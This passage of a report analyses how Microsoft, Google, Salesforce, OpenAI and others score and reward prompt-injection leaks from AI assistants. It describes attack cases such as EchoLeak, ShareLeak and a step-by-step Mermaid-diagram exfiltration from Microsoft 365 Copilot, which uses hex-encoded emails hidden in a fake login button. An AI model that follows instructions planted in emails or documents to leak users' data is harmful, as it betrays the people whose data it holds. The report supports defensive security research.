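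- **Scope** is gone. Scorers instead rate the losses in the vulnerable system and in any other systems separately. They still have to decide whether a mailbox is part of Copilot, but they no longer have to fit the answer into one yes-or-no rating.
- **Attack complexity** now concerns the defences that an attacker must get around. A new metric, attack requirements, covers conditions in the target that the attacker can't control, such as the need to win a race between two processes.

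The second half of that last change could help with unreliable models, but the first half creates a new problem. If Microsoft's classifier counts as a defence, evading it could raise the attack complexity and lower the score. A vendor might therefore get a lower score for a leak by adding a filter, even though the filter failed to stop the leak.

Version 4.0 also replaces the formula with a table of severity groups that experts ranked, and adjusts each score within its group. With NVD's ratings for EchoLeak and no loss in other systems, the score is 8.7 if user interaction is None and 7.1 if it is Passive. The same ratings gave 7.5 under version 3.1, so scores from the two versions are not comparable. The choice about user interaction now changes this leak's score by 1.6 points, compared with one point between None and Required in version 3.1.

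The new version of CVSS no longer lowers the score for an official fix, such as one that closes the channel through which data leaked. It also adds supplemental metrics, including one for whether an attacker can automate the attack, but FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specifies that these do not change the score.

### Scores for AI agents

Some security practitioners think no version of CVSS suits AI agents. Westcott argues in *AI Risk Scoring Frameworks* (2026) that methods built around CVE records were not made for agents. OWASP has responded with the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). It presented a draft in November 2025 and expected to release version 1.0 in 2026 (AppSec Adventures, *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats*, 2025). Version 0.8 came out on March 19, 2026.

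AIVSS starts from a CVSS score and adjusts it for what the agent can do. Giguere, in *Why We Need OWASP's AIVSS*, calls the added part the Agentic AI Risk Score. AI Era's *OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)* includes factors such as how independently the agent acts and which tools it can use, and the result is again scored from 0 to 10. AppSec Adventures also lists non-determinism, meaning the model may respond differently to the same input. Unpredictability appears to raise an AIVSS score, although it can lower a CVSS score by making an attack look complex.

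AI Era argues for the new system on the grounds that CVSS treats a flaw as a fixed property of code, while the danger of an AI flaw depends on how a company has set up the agent. This is true of base scores, but it overlooks CVSS's environmental metrics, which let customers adjust a score to their own systems. A company whose Copilot Studio agent could read only public brochures could set the loss of confidentiality to None, and its own score for ShareLeak would be 0 if the attack caused no other loss.

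AIVSS would be most useful for comparing leaks that CVSS treats alike. NVD scored EchoLeak 7.5, and Microsoft gave ShareLeak the same score. But in EchoLeak, Copilot wrote an answer, while ShareLeak's agent sent the email itself, which takes more autonomy and more powerful tools. AIVSS should therefore rate ShareLeak higher. Neither leak's CVE record contains the ratings needed to calculate how much higher, so any exact figure would be based on guessed ratings.

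The formula can also widen the gap between scores. Starlog describes a version of AIVSS that multiplies together nine AI-specific ratings, including data sensitivity, ethical implications and governance, and then multiplies the result by a factor for the model's complexity. If one scorer's ratings were each 10% higher than another's, the product of the nine would be 2.4 times as large. Scorers who can't agree on whether a click happened are unlikely to agree on nine broader judgements, and adding the ratings instead of multiplying them would magnify those disagreements less.

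OWASP intends AIVSS to inform decisions about whether to keep using an agent, limit its features or stop using it. AIVSS has one advantage over CVSS for the underlying problem, because CVSS can score a flaw only after someone finds it. If a company took away an agent's ability to send email unsupervised, the agent's AIVSS score should fall even if nobody had reported a leak.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days. In November 2026 it gave EchoLeak about 7%, a higher score than 94% of all vulnerabilities received. STAR Labs lists about 0.5% for CVE-2025-59252, which has the same CVSS vector. But Microsoft had long since fixed EchoLeak, and attackers can't target an old version of a hosted service. A forecast based on CVE records makes little sense for such a flaw, though an attacker might still find another way to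 make Copilot follow instructions in an email.

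## What does Microsoft pay for?

A finder's payment depends on which product leaked, how severe the leak is on Microsoft's own bug bar, which type of flaw the bounty team considers it to be, and how complete the report is. Microsoft's award tables don't use CVSS scores. Under the rules in force in late 2026, the published award for a zero-click leak ranges from $800 to $60,000, and Microsoft can also decide to pay nothing.

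### What the bug bar counts

Under its bug bar, Microsoft rates an injection that steals data as Critical if it requires no click and Important if it requires one. It gives the same ratings to injections that perform privileged actions as another user. Microsoft handles an injection that only influences the model's output separately, as a "content-related issue".

The bug bar has no Moderate or Low row for prompt injection, so a working leak should not be among the cases Microsoft closes without a fix. But Microsoft treats the table as guidelines and also considers how easy an attack is to carry out, so its staff can rate a leak differently, as they apparently did with SearchLeak.

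The 2023 version of the bug bar called this flaw "command injection". Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* explained that being able to insert text into a prompt was a vulnerability only if the text substantially changed what the model did, for example by giving it a completely different task. The term also covered non-text instructions, such as a specially made image.

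| | 2023 version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the flaw | Command injection | Prompt injection |
| What makes it a vulnerability | The model's behaviour changes substantially | The output has a specific security impact |
| What raises the severity | Other users see the manipulated response, or it affects decisions about them | The attacker steals data or acts as another user, especially without a click |
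| Manipulated output alone | Could count if another user saw it | Content issue with no severity |
| Extracting the system prompt | A listed type, with severity depending on how sensitive the prompt was | Not in scope, whatever the prompt contains |

Microsoft's current wording is narrower than its 2023 wording. FireTail's calendar invitation, whose invisible text changed what Gemini told the user, would probably have qualified under the 2023 wording because the manipulated answer reached someone other than the attacker. Under the current wording, it would be a content issue. So would an email that made Copilot give an employee the wrong bank account for an invoice, which could cost a company more than many data leaks. However, triage staff can apply the new test consistently. Nearly every successful injection changes the output, and the word "substantially" in the 2023 wording left staff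 to decide how much change was enough.

Microsoft's rule on system prompts is stricter than Google's 2025 rules because it excludes prompt extraction even if the prompt contains sensitive data. If a developer had put a password in the prompt, the finder would have to argue that the leak was ordinary information disclosure. But Microsoft rates extracting another user's input as Important if the input is confidential.

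### One leak, six possible awards

The Copilot bounty program lists awards by type of flaw, and prompt injection isn't one of the types. Suppose EchoLeak had worked against the consumer version of Copilot, which the program covers. A finder could argue for at least six rows:

| Award row | What in the attack fits it | Zero-click (Critical) | With a click (Important) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference manipulation | An email steers the model | $8,000 | $4,000 |
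| Improper input validation | The link filter misses one notation | $8,000 | $4,000 |
| Information disclosure | Private data reaches the attacker | $12,000 | $6,000 |
| Command injection | Microsoft's CVE record uses this term | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Server-side request forgery | A Teams service contacts the attacker's server | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Code injection | Only the injected instructions, if they count as code | $30,000 | $20,000 |

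The bug bar's section on prompt injection is headed "Inference Manipulation", which is also the name of the $8,000 row in the bounty table. A bounty team that matched the two documents by wording alone would therefore choose that award, the lowest in the table.

EchoLeak could also reasonably be classified as information disclosure, because it gave the attacker the data itself. Microsoft used "information disclosure" in the title of EchoLeak's CVE record, and in 2023 it explained that such flaws reveal data directly, while "inferential" disclosure only lets an attacker deduce something about the data.

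The CVE records for EchoLeak and ShareLeak are limited evidence that such leaks belong in the award table's command injection row, even though both records use that term. Microsoft also called prompt injection "command injection" in 2023, when it classified it under inference manipulation. The award table pairs the term with SQL injection, an attack on databases, which suggests that the row is for conventional flaws. A finder could still point out that Microsoft wrote the CVE records itself.

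Server-side request forgery is a better basis for a $20,000 award, because in EchoLeak a Microsoft server fetched an address for the attacker. Code injection is a poor fit because Copilot read English sentences and wrote an image link, and no program ran the attacker's code. That category would suit an assistant that executes commands.

Microsoft doesn't specify which row applies to a prompt-injection leak. It promises to pay the single highest award a report qualifies for, so a finder with a leak like this could reasonably expect $12,000 and ask for $20,000, though Microsoft decides what qualifies. The same uncertainty would apply to Reprompt, the one-click leak from personal Copilot, at the Important rate, where the plausible awards run from $4,000 to $10,000.

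The table also lists $20,000 for EchoLeak's server flaw and $8,000 for the model following instructions in a stranger's email. Engineers can fix the server flaw permanently, but the model would still follow such instructions afterward. A researcher who wants the larger award has a reason to focus the report on the server flaw.

### Incomplete reports

Until October 2026, Microsoft's payments depended on which of three quality levels a report met. According to Microsoft's *Example Report Submissions to the MSRC*, a low-quality report contained enough to reproduce the flaw but no reliable demonstration. A medium-quality report added a reliable demonstration with nothing unnecessary in it. A high-quality report also explained the flaw correctly, including its root cause "to the degree possible."

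Microsoft (2026) replaced the three levels with two, Complete and Not Complete, for reports submitted from October 20. The top awards for Copilot stayed the same, but the lower ones fell sharply. These are the sums for a Critical flaw:

| Award row | Before: high / medium / low quality | Now: complete / not complete |
|---|---|---|
| Inference manipulation | $8,000 / $5,000 / $2,000 | $8,000 / $800 |
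| Information disclosure | $12,000 / $8,000 / $4,000 | $12,000 / $1,200 |
| Command injection | $20,000 / $15,000 / $10,000 | $20,000 / $2,000 |
| Code injection | $30,000 / $20,000 / $10,000 | $30,000 / $3,000 |

Under the old system, a finder who already had a reliable demonstration of an information leak could earn $4,000 more by explaining it well. This rewarded finders for analysing the cause but put no pressure on Microsoft to fix more than the channel through which the data leaked.

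The old definitions called for a demonstration that reproduced the flaw reliably within a reasonable time, which is hard to provide for many prompt injections. If "Complete" includes a similar condition, a finder whose attack succeeds only occasionally now risks losing 90% of the award. Under the old system, the same finder could have received the low-quality rate, a quarter to a half of the maximum for the rows above.

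### Copilot Studio reverses the order

The awards are quite different for Copilot Studio, which belongs to the Dynamics 365 and Power Platform program. There, Microsoft pays $30,000 for Critical inference manipulation, $20,000 for code injection, and $12,000 each for information disclosure, command injection and server-side request forgery.

As Capsule described ShareLeak, no employee had to click anything, so a similar leak reported today should be Critical. It would earn $30,000 as inference manipulation but $12,000 as command injection, the label in ShareLeak's CVE record. In the consumer Copilot program, the command-injection label would raise the award from $8,000 to $20,000.

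Microsoft doesn't explain in its rules why it pays nearly four times as much for steering a model in Copilot Studio as in personal Copilot. The reason may be that Copilot Studio agents can handle business records and act on them, while a personal Copilot account holds one person's data. That would justify higher rewards for Copilot Studio overall, but not the reversed order of rewards for model steering and server flaws, since a server flaw in a business product should also be worth more.

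Microsoft added an AI category in April 2025 and revised this program on September 14, 2026. It already listed $30,000 for high-quality reports before the September revision. The main change was to rewards for flaws that cross from one customer organisation's part of the cloud, called a tenant, to another's. Microsoft replaced a flat $20,000 for cross-tenant information disclosure with a bonus of 100% for Critical flaws and 50% for Important ones.

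The program's published maximum therefore rose from $30,000 to $60,000. Among the standard awards, only those in the two AI categories reach $60,000 when doubled, because the highest conventional award is $20,000.

A prompt-injection leak may not qualify for the bonus. Microsoft defines a cross-tenant vulnerability as a server-side flaw that lets an attacker in one tenant reach the data of any other tenant, not only a predetermined one. ShareLeak worked only against organisations that had connected a public form to an agent, so the case for a bonus is weak. The case would be stronger for an attack that began with an email to an assistant used by every customer, since the attacker could choose almost any target.

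### Which assistant is covered

Microsoft sells several products under the Copilot name, and a finder who attacks the wrong one may have no award table to rely on.

| Product | Program | Critical information disclosure | Critical inference manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer Copilot, tested with a personal account | Copilot | $12,000 | $8,000 |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, tested with a work or school account | Event program, February 17 to March 18, 2026 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
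| Online versions of Outlook, Teams, SharePoint and similar services | M365 | $12,000 | No such row |
| Copilot Studio and Dynamics 365 | Dynamics 365 and Power Platform | $12,000 | $30,000 |

The consumer program covers Copilot on the web, in the Edge browser, in Windows, on phones, and on WhatsApp and Telegram. In February 2025, Microsoft began paying up to $5,000 for Moderate flaws (*Exciting updates to the Copilot (AI) Bounty Program*). This change has little effect on prompt-injection leaks, because the AI bug bar has no Moderate row for them. But Microsoft also added to the program its bug bar for online services, which bases severity mainly on the class of data exposed. A zero-click leak of harmless data could be Critical on the AI bug bar and lower on the online services one, and the program's rules don't specify which rating takes precedence.

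EchoLeak and SearchLeak both affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace product, which has had less bounty coverage than the consumer version. In early 2026, Microsoft ran a dedicated 30-day program for it, open only to participants in Zero Day Quest, the company's live hacking event. Microsoft's *Bounty Programs*, an overview last revised in August 2025, describes the event as invite-only and lists no permanent program for the product. During the 30-day program, a high-quality report of Critical information disclosure earned a third less for the workplace product than for the consumer one, though a company's mailboxes and files are probably the more valuable target.

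Microsoft's *M365 Bounty Program* covers many of the services that Microsoft 365 Copilot draws data from, but it doesn't list Copilot itself. It also covers supporting resources that are core to a listed service, so the Teams service in EchoLeak might have qualified on its own as server-side request forgery, for $12,000 at the Critical rate. A finder can't collect twice by splitting a chain between programs, because Microsoft pays only one award per submission, the highest available from any one program.

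Microsoft narrowed the gap in December 2025. In *Evolving our approach to coordinated security research* (2025), Tom Gallagher, a vice president at MSRC, announced that a critical vulnerability with a "direct and demonstrable impact" on any Microsoft online service would be eligible for an award, even if the service has no bounty program or the faulty code belongs to someone else. New services are in scope as soon as Microsoft releases them. A Critical leak from Microsoft 365 Copilot should therefore qualify, though the announcement gives no award amounts.

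It makes no such promise for Important flaws. In the consumer program, a leak that needs a click earns half as much as one that doesn't under most of the plausible rows, but in Microsoft 365 Copilot, needing a click can remove the guarantee of payment. The finder may still be paid if Microsoft makes a discretionary payment under the Standard Award Policy or rates the leak Critical anyway, as it did with SearchLeak.

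### Adam Logue's unpaid leak

The clearest public refusal involved Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025. daily.dev's *Microsoft 365 Copilot arbitrary data exfiltration via Mermaid diagrams* summarises the attack, which the researcher Adam Logue built around Mermaid, a notation for describing diagrams in text:

1. The attacker put instructions in an Excel document.
2. When Copilot processed the document, the instructions made it fetch private data, such as the user's recent emails.
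3. Copilot converted the emails to hexadecimal, a notation that uses only digits and the letters A to F.
4. Copilot drew a Mermaid diagram styled to look like a login button and put the converted emails in the button's link.
5. The user clicked the button, which sent the data to the attacker's server.

According to Red Hot Cyber, the user would believe they had to click to see the document's sensitive content. An earlier Mermaid attack on Cursor, a coding tool, needed no click because it used remote images. Logue drew on Microsoft's own research into detecting when a model drifts from its task.

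Rewterz's *Microsoft 365 Copilot prompt injection flaw enables data theft* dates the vulnerability report to August 15. Microsoft had trouble reproducing the attack at first, but confirmed it and fixed the flaw by September. The fix stopped users from interacting with dynamic content in the diagrams. This channel fix removed the button but didn't address Copilot's tendency to follow instructions in a spreadsheet.

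Microsoft accepted the leak as real and changed its product in response, but Logue received no bounty, only because Microsoft 365 Copilot was out of scope at the time. Under the bug bar, the leak's severity was Important because it needed a click. A complete report of the same flaw in consumer Copilot would now earn $6,000 as information disclosure. During the 2026 event, a participant could have earned up to $4,000 for reporting it in Microsoft 365 Copilot.

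The December 2025 expansion would not have guaranteed Logue a payment either, because it promises awards only for Critical flaws. Under Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines*, a researcher who reports a flaw in an uncovered product is not paid even if Microsoft adds the product later. The same rule applies to anything reported before the expansion, including EchoLeak, which Aim reported in January 2025.

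Finders who earn no bounty can still get public credit. Microsoft gives "special mentions" for valid reports and lists finders in its security guide if their reports lead to published CVE records. It promises those records only for Critical cloud flaws, so the finder of a leak that needs a click may miss out on the listing too.

### Exclusions

Even in a covered product, Microsoft may refuse to pay for prompt-injection reports about attacks that affect only the attacker, attempts to extract the system prompt, or cases where the model only appears to run code. These exclusions match the bug bar, so they rarely change the outcome for a leak that exposes someone else's data, though other exclusions could.

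Microsoft may decline reports about "vulnerability patterns or categories" for which it is investigating broad mitigations. The M365 program gives examples, including dependency confusion, in which an attacker tricks software into installing a malicious package, but the Copilot program gives none. Read literally, the exclusion could cover every prompt-injection leak, since Microsoft develops general defences such as Spotlighting against the whole category, but this is hard to reconcile with the award table, which has a row for inference manipulation, and with Microsoft's promise to pay the first outside finder of a flaw its own staff already know about. Microsoft still decides whether a report describes a known flaw, which qualifies, or a known pattern, which may not.

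This exclusion could also deny researchers rewards once Microsoft starts on a root-cause fix. A company redesigning how its assistant handles outside text has a fair reason not to pay for more examples of the old problem. But until the redesign is finished, customers remain exposed to each new channel, and outside researchers would have no financial reason to look for one.

The rules for the Microsoft 365 Copilot event excluded vulnerabilities in "a user-created agent that has an insecure design or implementation." The Dynamics program more broadly excludes user-created apps and security mistakes by users or administrators, even though Copilot Studio is made for customers to create agents. A finder has to show that the platform is at fault to be paid. ShareLeak would pass this test, because only Microsoft could have kept the form's text separate from the agent's instructions. The replica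 of McKinsey's agent would be a harder case, because its builder chose what it could read and send.

The Dynamics program also excludes flaws that Microsoft addresses by changing only its documentation. Whether the finder of a leak is paid can therefore depend on whether Microsoft changes the product or just warns customers about their settings.

All the programs exclude attacks that need "extensive or unlikely user actions". A single click can't count as extensive, since the bug bar has a row for it. An attack might count if the victim had to open a file, ask a particular question and then approve several actions. Tenable's attack on GitHub Copilot Chat came close to this.

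### The price of taking the money

A finder who wants an award must accept limits on what to disclose and when. Under the terms of November 20, 2026, finders must keep reports confidential while Microsoft works on them and, for 30 days after the fix, withhold details that would help attackers. Security researchers often use deadlines to make vendors act, but a finder who sets Microsoft a deadline at any point forfeits the bounty. Some may also want to publish early to start the CVE Program's 72-hour procedure, but they could lose the award by doing so.

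Finders can formally challenge a decision on severity, eligibility or amount once, in writing, within 30 days, for example to argue that a leak belongs in the $12,000 row instead of the $8,000 one. Microsoft's answer is final.

If two people report the same issue, Microsoft pays for the first eligible report, though it may pay the second person for new information. The terms don't define "the same issue", so it is unclear whether a second leak through a different channel is a duplicate or, as Thacker argues, a new bug.

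Microsoft's published totals don't show how often it pays for reports of Copilot leaks. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges* gives a total of over $20 million for 2,531 eligible reports between July 2025 and June 2026, an average of about $7,900. The total includes $2.3 million from live hacking initiatives such as Zero Day Quest, and the largest single award was $200,000. AI contributed to a sharp rise in reports in the second half of that period, which may be one reason Microsoft later cut its payments for incomplete ones.

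The December 2025 expansion accounts for a small part of the money. According to ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program*, it brought in more than 300 additional reports and led to over $800,000 in awards that Microsoft would not previously have paid. Those figures cover all of Microsoft's online services and third-party code, and are not broken down by product or type of flaw. Some of the money may have gone to finders of Microsoft 365 Copilot leaks.

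## What do Google, Salesforce and other vendors pay for?

Google's awards for prompt-injection leaks are easier to predict than Microsoft's because one of Google's categories matches this kind of leak almost exactly. A researcher who makes Gemini send out another person's sensitive data can earn up to $15,000 before bonuses. Salesforce runs a large bounty program but has not announced a reward amount for the same attack. OpenAI and GitHub pay only for leaks that meet their own conditions.

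### Abuse risks and vulnerabilities

Google (2023) published its first reward criteria for AI flaws in October 2023, as part of its program for abuse risks. Google defines an abuse risk as a product feature that can cause unexpected damage when someone uses it in an unexpected way. A security vulnerability is a loophole that needs a fix, but an abuse risk often comes with a useful feature, so Google tends to keep the feature and add protections against large-scale misuse.

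One of Google's examples is a social network that lets people import their contacts to see which friends have joined. This does no harm with one person's address book, but the network needs a quota on lookups to stop spammers from using the feature to build a large database of users.

A data leak through prompt injection is closer to what Google calls a vulnerability than to an abuse risk. A single hostile email can expose someone's whole mailbox, and no quota would prevent that, whereas contact lookups do serious harm only in bulk. Prompt injection does resemble an abuse risk in one way, because an assistant that summarises email has to read strangers' text.

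In early 2025, Google based its rewards for abuse reports on impact and probability. A report rated high on both earned up to $13,337, one rated medium on both earned $1,337, and one rated low on both earned only public credit. In judging probability, Google considered what the attacker needed beforehand and how likely the victim was to notice. A leak like EchoLeak, which needed only an email and showed the victim almost nothing, would presumably have rated high on probability.

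Google's rules covered injections that change a victim's account and injections into tools that make decisions about people. They had no row for an injection that only copied data out, though a general row for any valid security or abuse issue could have covered it. Google's panel could also count one report as several bugs, or pay once for several closely related reports. Thacker's complaint about duplicates concerns this kind of decision.

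### The AI program of October 2025

On October 6, 2025, Google launched a separate bug bounty program for AI flaws. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) announced it alongside other security work in *How we're securing the AI frontier*. Google admitted that "the scope of AI rewards wasn't always clear" under the old arrangement, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*.

The new program has eight categories. Particle.news' *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000* lists the highest awards for the five most valuable:

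| Category | What the attacker does | Highest base award |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue actions | Changes the victim's account or data, with a clear security impact | $20,000 |
| Sensitive data exfiltration | Leaks sensitive information without the user's approval | $15,000 |
| Phishing enablement | Plants lasting web code on a Google site, where other users see it without a warning | $5,000 |
| Model theft | Extracts a model's parameters | $5,000 |
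| Context manipulation | Makes lasting changes to the victim's AI environment | $5,000 |

The other three categories cover bypassed access controls, unauthorised use of features and persistent denial of service.

The award also depends on the product. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the flagship tier contains Google Search, the Gemini apps and the core Workspace applications, including Gmail and Calendar. AI Studio, the coding agent Jules and the remaining Workspace applications are in the standard tier. Most other AI features in Google products are in a third tier, called "other".

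Google pays up to $20,000 for a rogue action in a flagship product and up to $15,000 in a standard one. For sensitive data exfiltration, it pays up to $15,000 in either of those tiers and up to $10,000 in the third, so a leak from Jules, a standard product, can earn as much as one from Gmail, a flagship.

Google adds bonuses for well-written and novel reports, which can raise the $20,000 award to $30,000. If the same 1.5 multiplier applies to data leaks, it raises their maximum award from $15,000 to $22,500.

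### Why stealing email qualifies and a jailbreak doesn't

Press accounts of Google's AI bounty program seem to contradict each other on prompt injection. SecurityWeek reports that Google left prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues out of scope, while TechRadar lists prompt injections among the flaws the program covers. Google's examples of qualifying attacks resolve the conflict. Briefly's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* mentions two, both of which use injection. In one, an indirect injection makes Google Home unlock a door. In the other, an injection makes the assistant summarise all of someone's email and send the summary to the attacker.

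Google pays for harm that a prompt injection causes to someone else, not for the injection itself. A person who prompts Gemini into producing offensive text has affected only their own session. Google treats this as a content issue and asks users to report it through the product's feedback button, where they can include the model and the context. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) also quotes Google as saying that fully preventing jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible."

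Whether an injection is direct or indirect only roughly predicts whether Google will pay for it. In an attack like Reprompt, a link runs the attacker's prompt in the victim's own session. The prompt reaches the model as a direct injection would, but the attack steals the victim's data, so it should qualify under Google's criteria. FireTail's calendar invitation was an indirect injection, but it only misled the reader, so it probably still wouldn't qualify.

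The email example could fit either of the top two categories. Briefly's article presents it as a rogue action and also calls it data exfiltration. An assistant that sends an email has arguably changed the victim's account, so this attack could earn $5,000 more than one that leaks the same data through an image address. Google promises the highest reward that a report qualifies for, which should favour the finder when categories overlap.

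The words "without user approval" could also lead to disputes. For example, Google could argue that the user in Odson and Morris's attack approved the leak by accepting the "visual debug token".

### What Google has paid so far

Google paid over $890,000 through its AI program in 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025*. This was about 5% of the $17.1 million it paid for all flaws. Chrome researchers received just over $3.7 million and cloud researchers more than $3.5 million. Google also paid $250,000 rewards for attacks that fully escaped Chrome's sandbox, more than eight times the maximum for an AI flaw.

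The AI total isn't broken down by category, so it doesn't show how much went to finders of prompt-injection leaks. A large part was probably paid at live events. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* describes an invitation-only AI hacking event in Tokyo that April, where researchers filed more than 70 reports and earned over $400,000. That is roughly $5,700 per report, but Google chose the participants, so the average isn't a good guide to what an ordinary finder would earn.

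The published totals are also hard to reconcile. In October 2025, Google said it had paid more than $430,000 in AI rewards to date. If that figure included the Tokyo event, all other AI reports over two years would have earned very little, and Google would have paid about half of its 2025 total in the last three months of the year. More likely, the October figure left out the event, or Google later counted some rewards differently.

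In spring 2026, Google raised its rewards for Android and lowered those for Chrome, according to Paganini's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* (2026). ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026) links the change to a surge of AI-assisted reports, many of them about flaws that nobody could exploit in practice.

That announcement did not concern the AI program, but the programs overlap. In 2025 Google added reward categories for AI features to the Chrome program and paid Android researchers for weaknesses in the version of Gemini that runs on phones. A leak through a browser assistant may therefore come under Chrome's rules instead of the AI table.

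### Salesforce's invitation-only program

Salesforce started its bug bounty in 2015 and has since spent over $30.4 million on it. Salesforce says it paid more than $6.2 million in 2025, the most in any year. That year, 696 researchers submitted over 4,000 reports. The largest award to date is $60,000.

These figures work out to about $8,900 per participant and $1,550 per report. The per-report figure isn't comparable with Microsoft's average of about $7,900, because Microsoft counted only eligible reports and Salesforce seems to have counted every report of a potential flaw.

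The announcement contains no price list and doesn't name Agentforce, so a finder can't tell from it whether a leak like PipeLeak qualifies or what it would earn. The $60,000 award is little guide either, since Salesforce doesn't identify the flaw it paid for.

Salesforce invites researchers to look for "complex AI logic flaws" and to test AI agents against manipulation, which describes prompt injection well. But when Capsule disclosed PipeLeak, Salesforce called the route the data took out "configuration-specific". If its bounty team excludes problems that depend on customers' settings, as Microsoft does for Copilot Studio, researchers could receive nothing for reporting a working leak.

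Researchers have to ask Salesforce for an invitation to its program. A company can have good reasons for this, such as wanting to work closely with people whose reports it trusts. Private programs are fairly rare, or at least rarely visible. Piao and colleagues found that, of 264 AI vendors, ten had rules that only invited researchers could read.

Salesforce's secrecy about its awards probably matters little to a security company such as Capsule, which gains publicity from disclosing a leak even if it gets no bounty. For an independent researcher, it makes Agentforce a riskier product to research than Copilot Studio, the closest competing product, for which Microsoft publishes its awards.

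### OpenAI's reproducibility rule

In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty, alongside its older security program, for AI abuse that might not count as a security vulnerability. The new program covers attacks in which an outsider's text hijacks a victim's agent and makes it leak sensitive information or do something harmful. Jailbreaks are out of scope, though OpenAI sometimes runs private campaigns for particular kinds of jailbreak, such as those involving biological risks.

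OpenAI requires the attack to work at least half the time. This saves it from chasing results that appeared only once, and gives researchers a clearer target than Microsoft's old requirement of a "reliable" demonstration. But the threshold is high for an attack that takes almost no effort to repeat. If an injected email succeeds 30% of the time and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends two has a 51% chance that at least one works. OpenAI doesn't specify whether a researcher may count the two emails as one attack.

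Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* lists a maximum award of $7,500, half of Google's base award for sensitive data. To earn it, a researcher must report a severe, consistently reproducible flaw and recommend a fix. For flaws outside the listed categories, OpenAI may pay if there are "actionable, discrete remediation steps." Researchers seeking payment under this clause have a reason to concentrate on the channel through which data leaks, because blocking an image address easily meets that description, while stopping a model from following strangers' instructions does not.

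OpenAI's early payments were small, averaging $500 for two reports, according to an article by Quinn on the news site DIGIT a few days after the launch. The older security program had rewarded 417 flaws in all and paid an average of $590.95 over the previous three months. Two reports are too few to show what OpenAI will pay for a serious leak.

OpenAI's staff can move a report between the two programs. This would help with a leak like the one PromptArmor found in OpenAI's conversation logs, where an injection supplied the image address but an ordinary web page loaded the image.

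Microsoft excludes flaws in OpenAI's models and asks researchers to report them to OpenAI. But OpenAI's injection category covers agents such as its own browser and ChatGPT Agent, so a researcher who describes a Copilot leak as a model flaw could be paid by neither company. It would be safer to describe what Copilot did with the victim's data.

### Anthropic's bounty

Anthropic has closed its separate disclosure program to new reports and now directs researchers to its bug bounty on HackerOne, a platform that runs such programs for many companies (Anthropic, 2026). Disclosure programs normally accept reports without paying for them. Anthropic won't pay for a report that lacks the detail needed to reproduce the flaw.

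Anthropic has also paid for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safety measures across many topics. Google and OpenAI exclude these from their public AI programs. In 2025 Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for verified ones. The offer was meant to test Claude's safeguards against harmful requests, which is a different problem from leaking someone's email.

Anthropic's refusal to fix the flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions is the clearest evidence of how it might treat such a leak. Anthropic argued that users had chosen the permissions themselves. That argument would be harder to apply to a leak that works under default settings in a service Anthropic hosts.

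### What 264 vendors' policies cover

These companies are among the most prominent AI vendors, and many smaller ones have no bounty. Piao and colleagues took 264 companies from nine lists of AI products by the market-research firm Gartner, to avoid relying on companies' own claims to be AI businesses. They searched bounty platforms, company websites and the standard files where websites list security contacts, and collected 168 policies.

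Forty-eight companies mentioned AI flaws. The researchers divided the relevant text into 422 passages and sorted them by theme. As a check, two researchers independently sorted the same 100 passages. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Of the vendors studied, 36% offered no way to report a flaw, 40% ran paid programs, and about 16% had a formal program without payment. Only 18% mentioned AI flaws, though 48% of companies that provide models did. Of the policies that mentioned AI, 67% promised researchers some legal protection, compared with 18% of the rest.

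Few policies took a position on any one type of AI flaw:

| How the policy describes the flaw | Accepts it | Excludes it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Data leakage | 4 | 2 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |

Vendors were most willing to accept flaws that their policies described as breaches of ordinary security, such as access to another customer's data. This supports Thacker's advice to name the leak rather than the injection in a report's title. The same attack could fall under the first or second row depending on how the finder describes it.

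The counts for prompt injection come from only 14 companies, and a simple yes or no leaves out important conditions. Piao and colleagues note that some vendors exclude injection unless it leads to something worse, such as running code on another computer. Google's current program would be hard to place in the table because it excludes prompt injection by name but pays for the leaks it causes.

A written policy also doesn't determine how a vendor handles a report. The policy for Cursor, a coding tool, did not mention AI flaws, but the vendor had fixed a prompt injection flaw that let an attacker run code.

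Vendors most often excluded AI flaws for lack of demonstrated impact (eight vendors) or because they considered the model's behaviour expected (seven). Five said the results weren't reproducible, and only two said they couldn't patch the flaw. Vendors therefore refuse more often because they doubt the harm than because they consider prompt injection unsolvable.

Thirty-three programs published enough to show what they paid for AI flaws. Twenty paid the same as for conventional flaws, nine paid more than for most conventional flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. No vendor's top award for an AI flaw exceeded its top award for a conventional one. The same is true of Google's later program.

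The study covers policy changes up to August 2025, before Google's AI program and OpenAI's safety bounty began. Its early history also needs checking, because it lists the software company Asana as accepting prompt-injection reports in March 2020 in one place and June 2020 in another. Both dates are more than two years before ChatGPT made the subject widely known.

### Floods of AI-written reports

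Bounty teams have had to read far more reports since researchers began using AI to find and describe flaws. In a post about its program, GitHub complained of a sharp increase in reports that showed no real impact, including attacks that worked only in theory. It added that some other programs had shut down.

GitHub allows researchers to use AI if they check the results. It now requires a working demonstration and gives branded merchandise instead of money for minor reports that lead to a small fix. In July, GitHub (2026) split its bounty into a public program and VIP, an invitation-only program for proven researchers.

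| Severity | Public award | VIP award |
|---|---|---|
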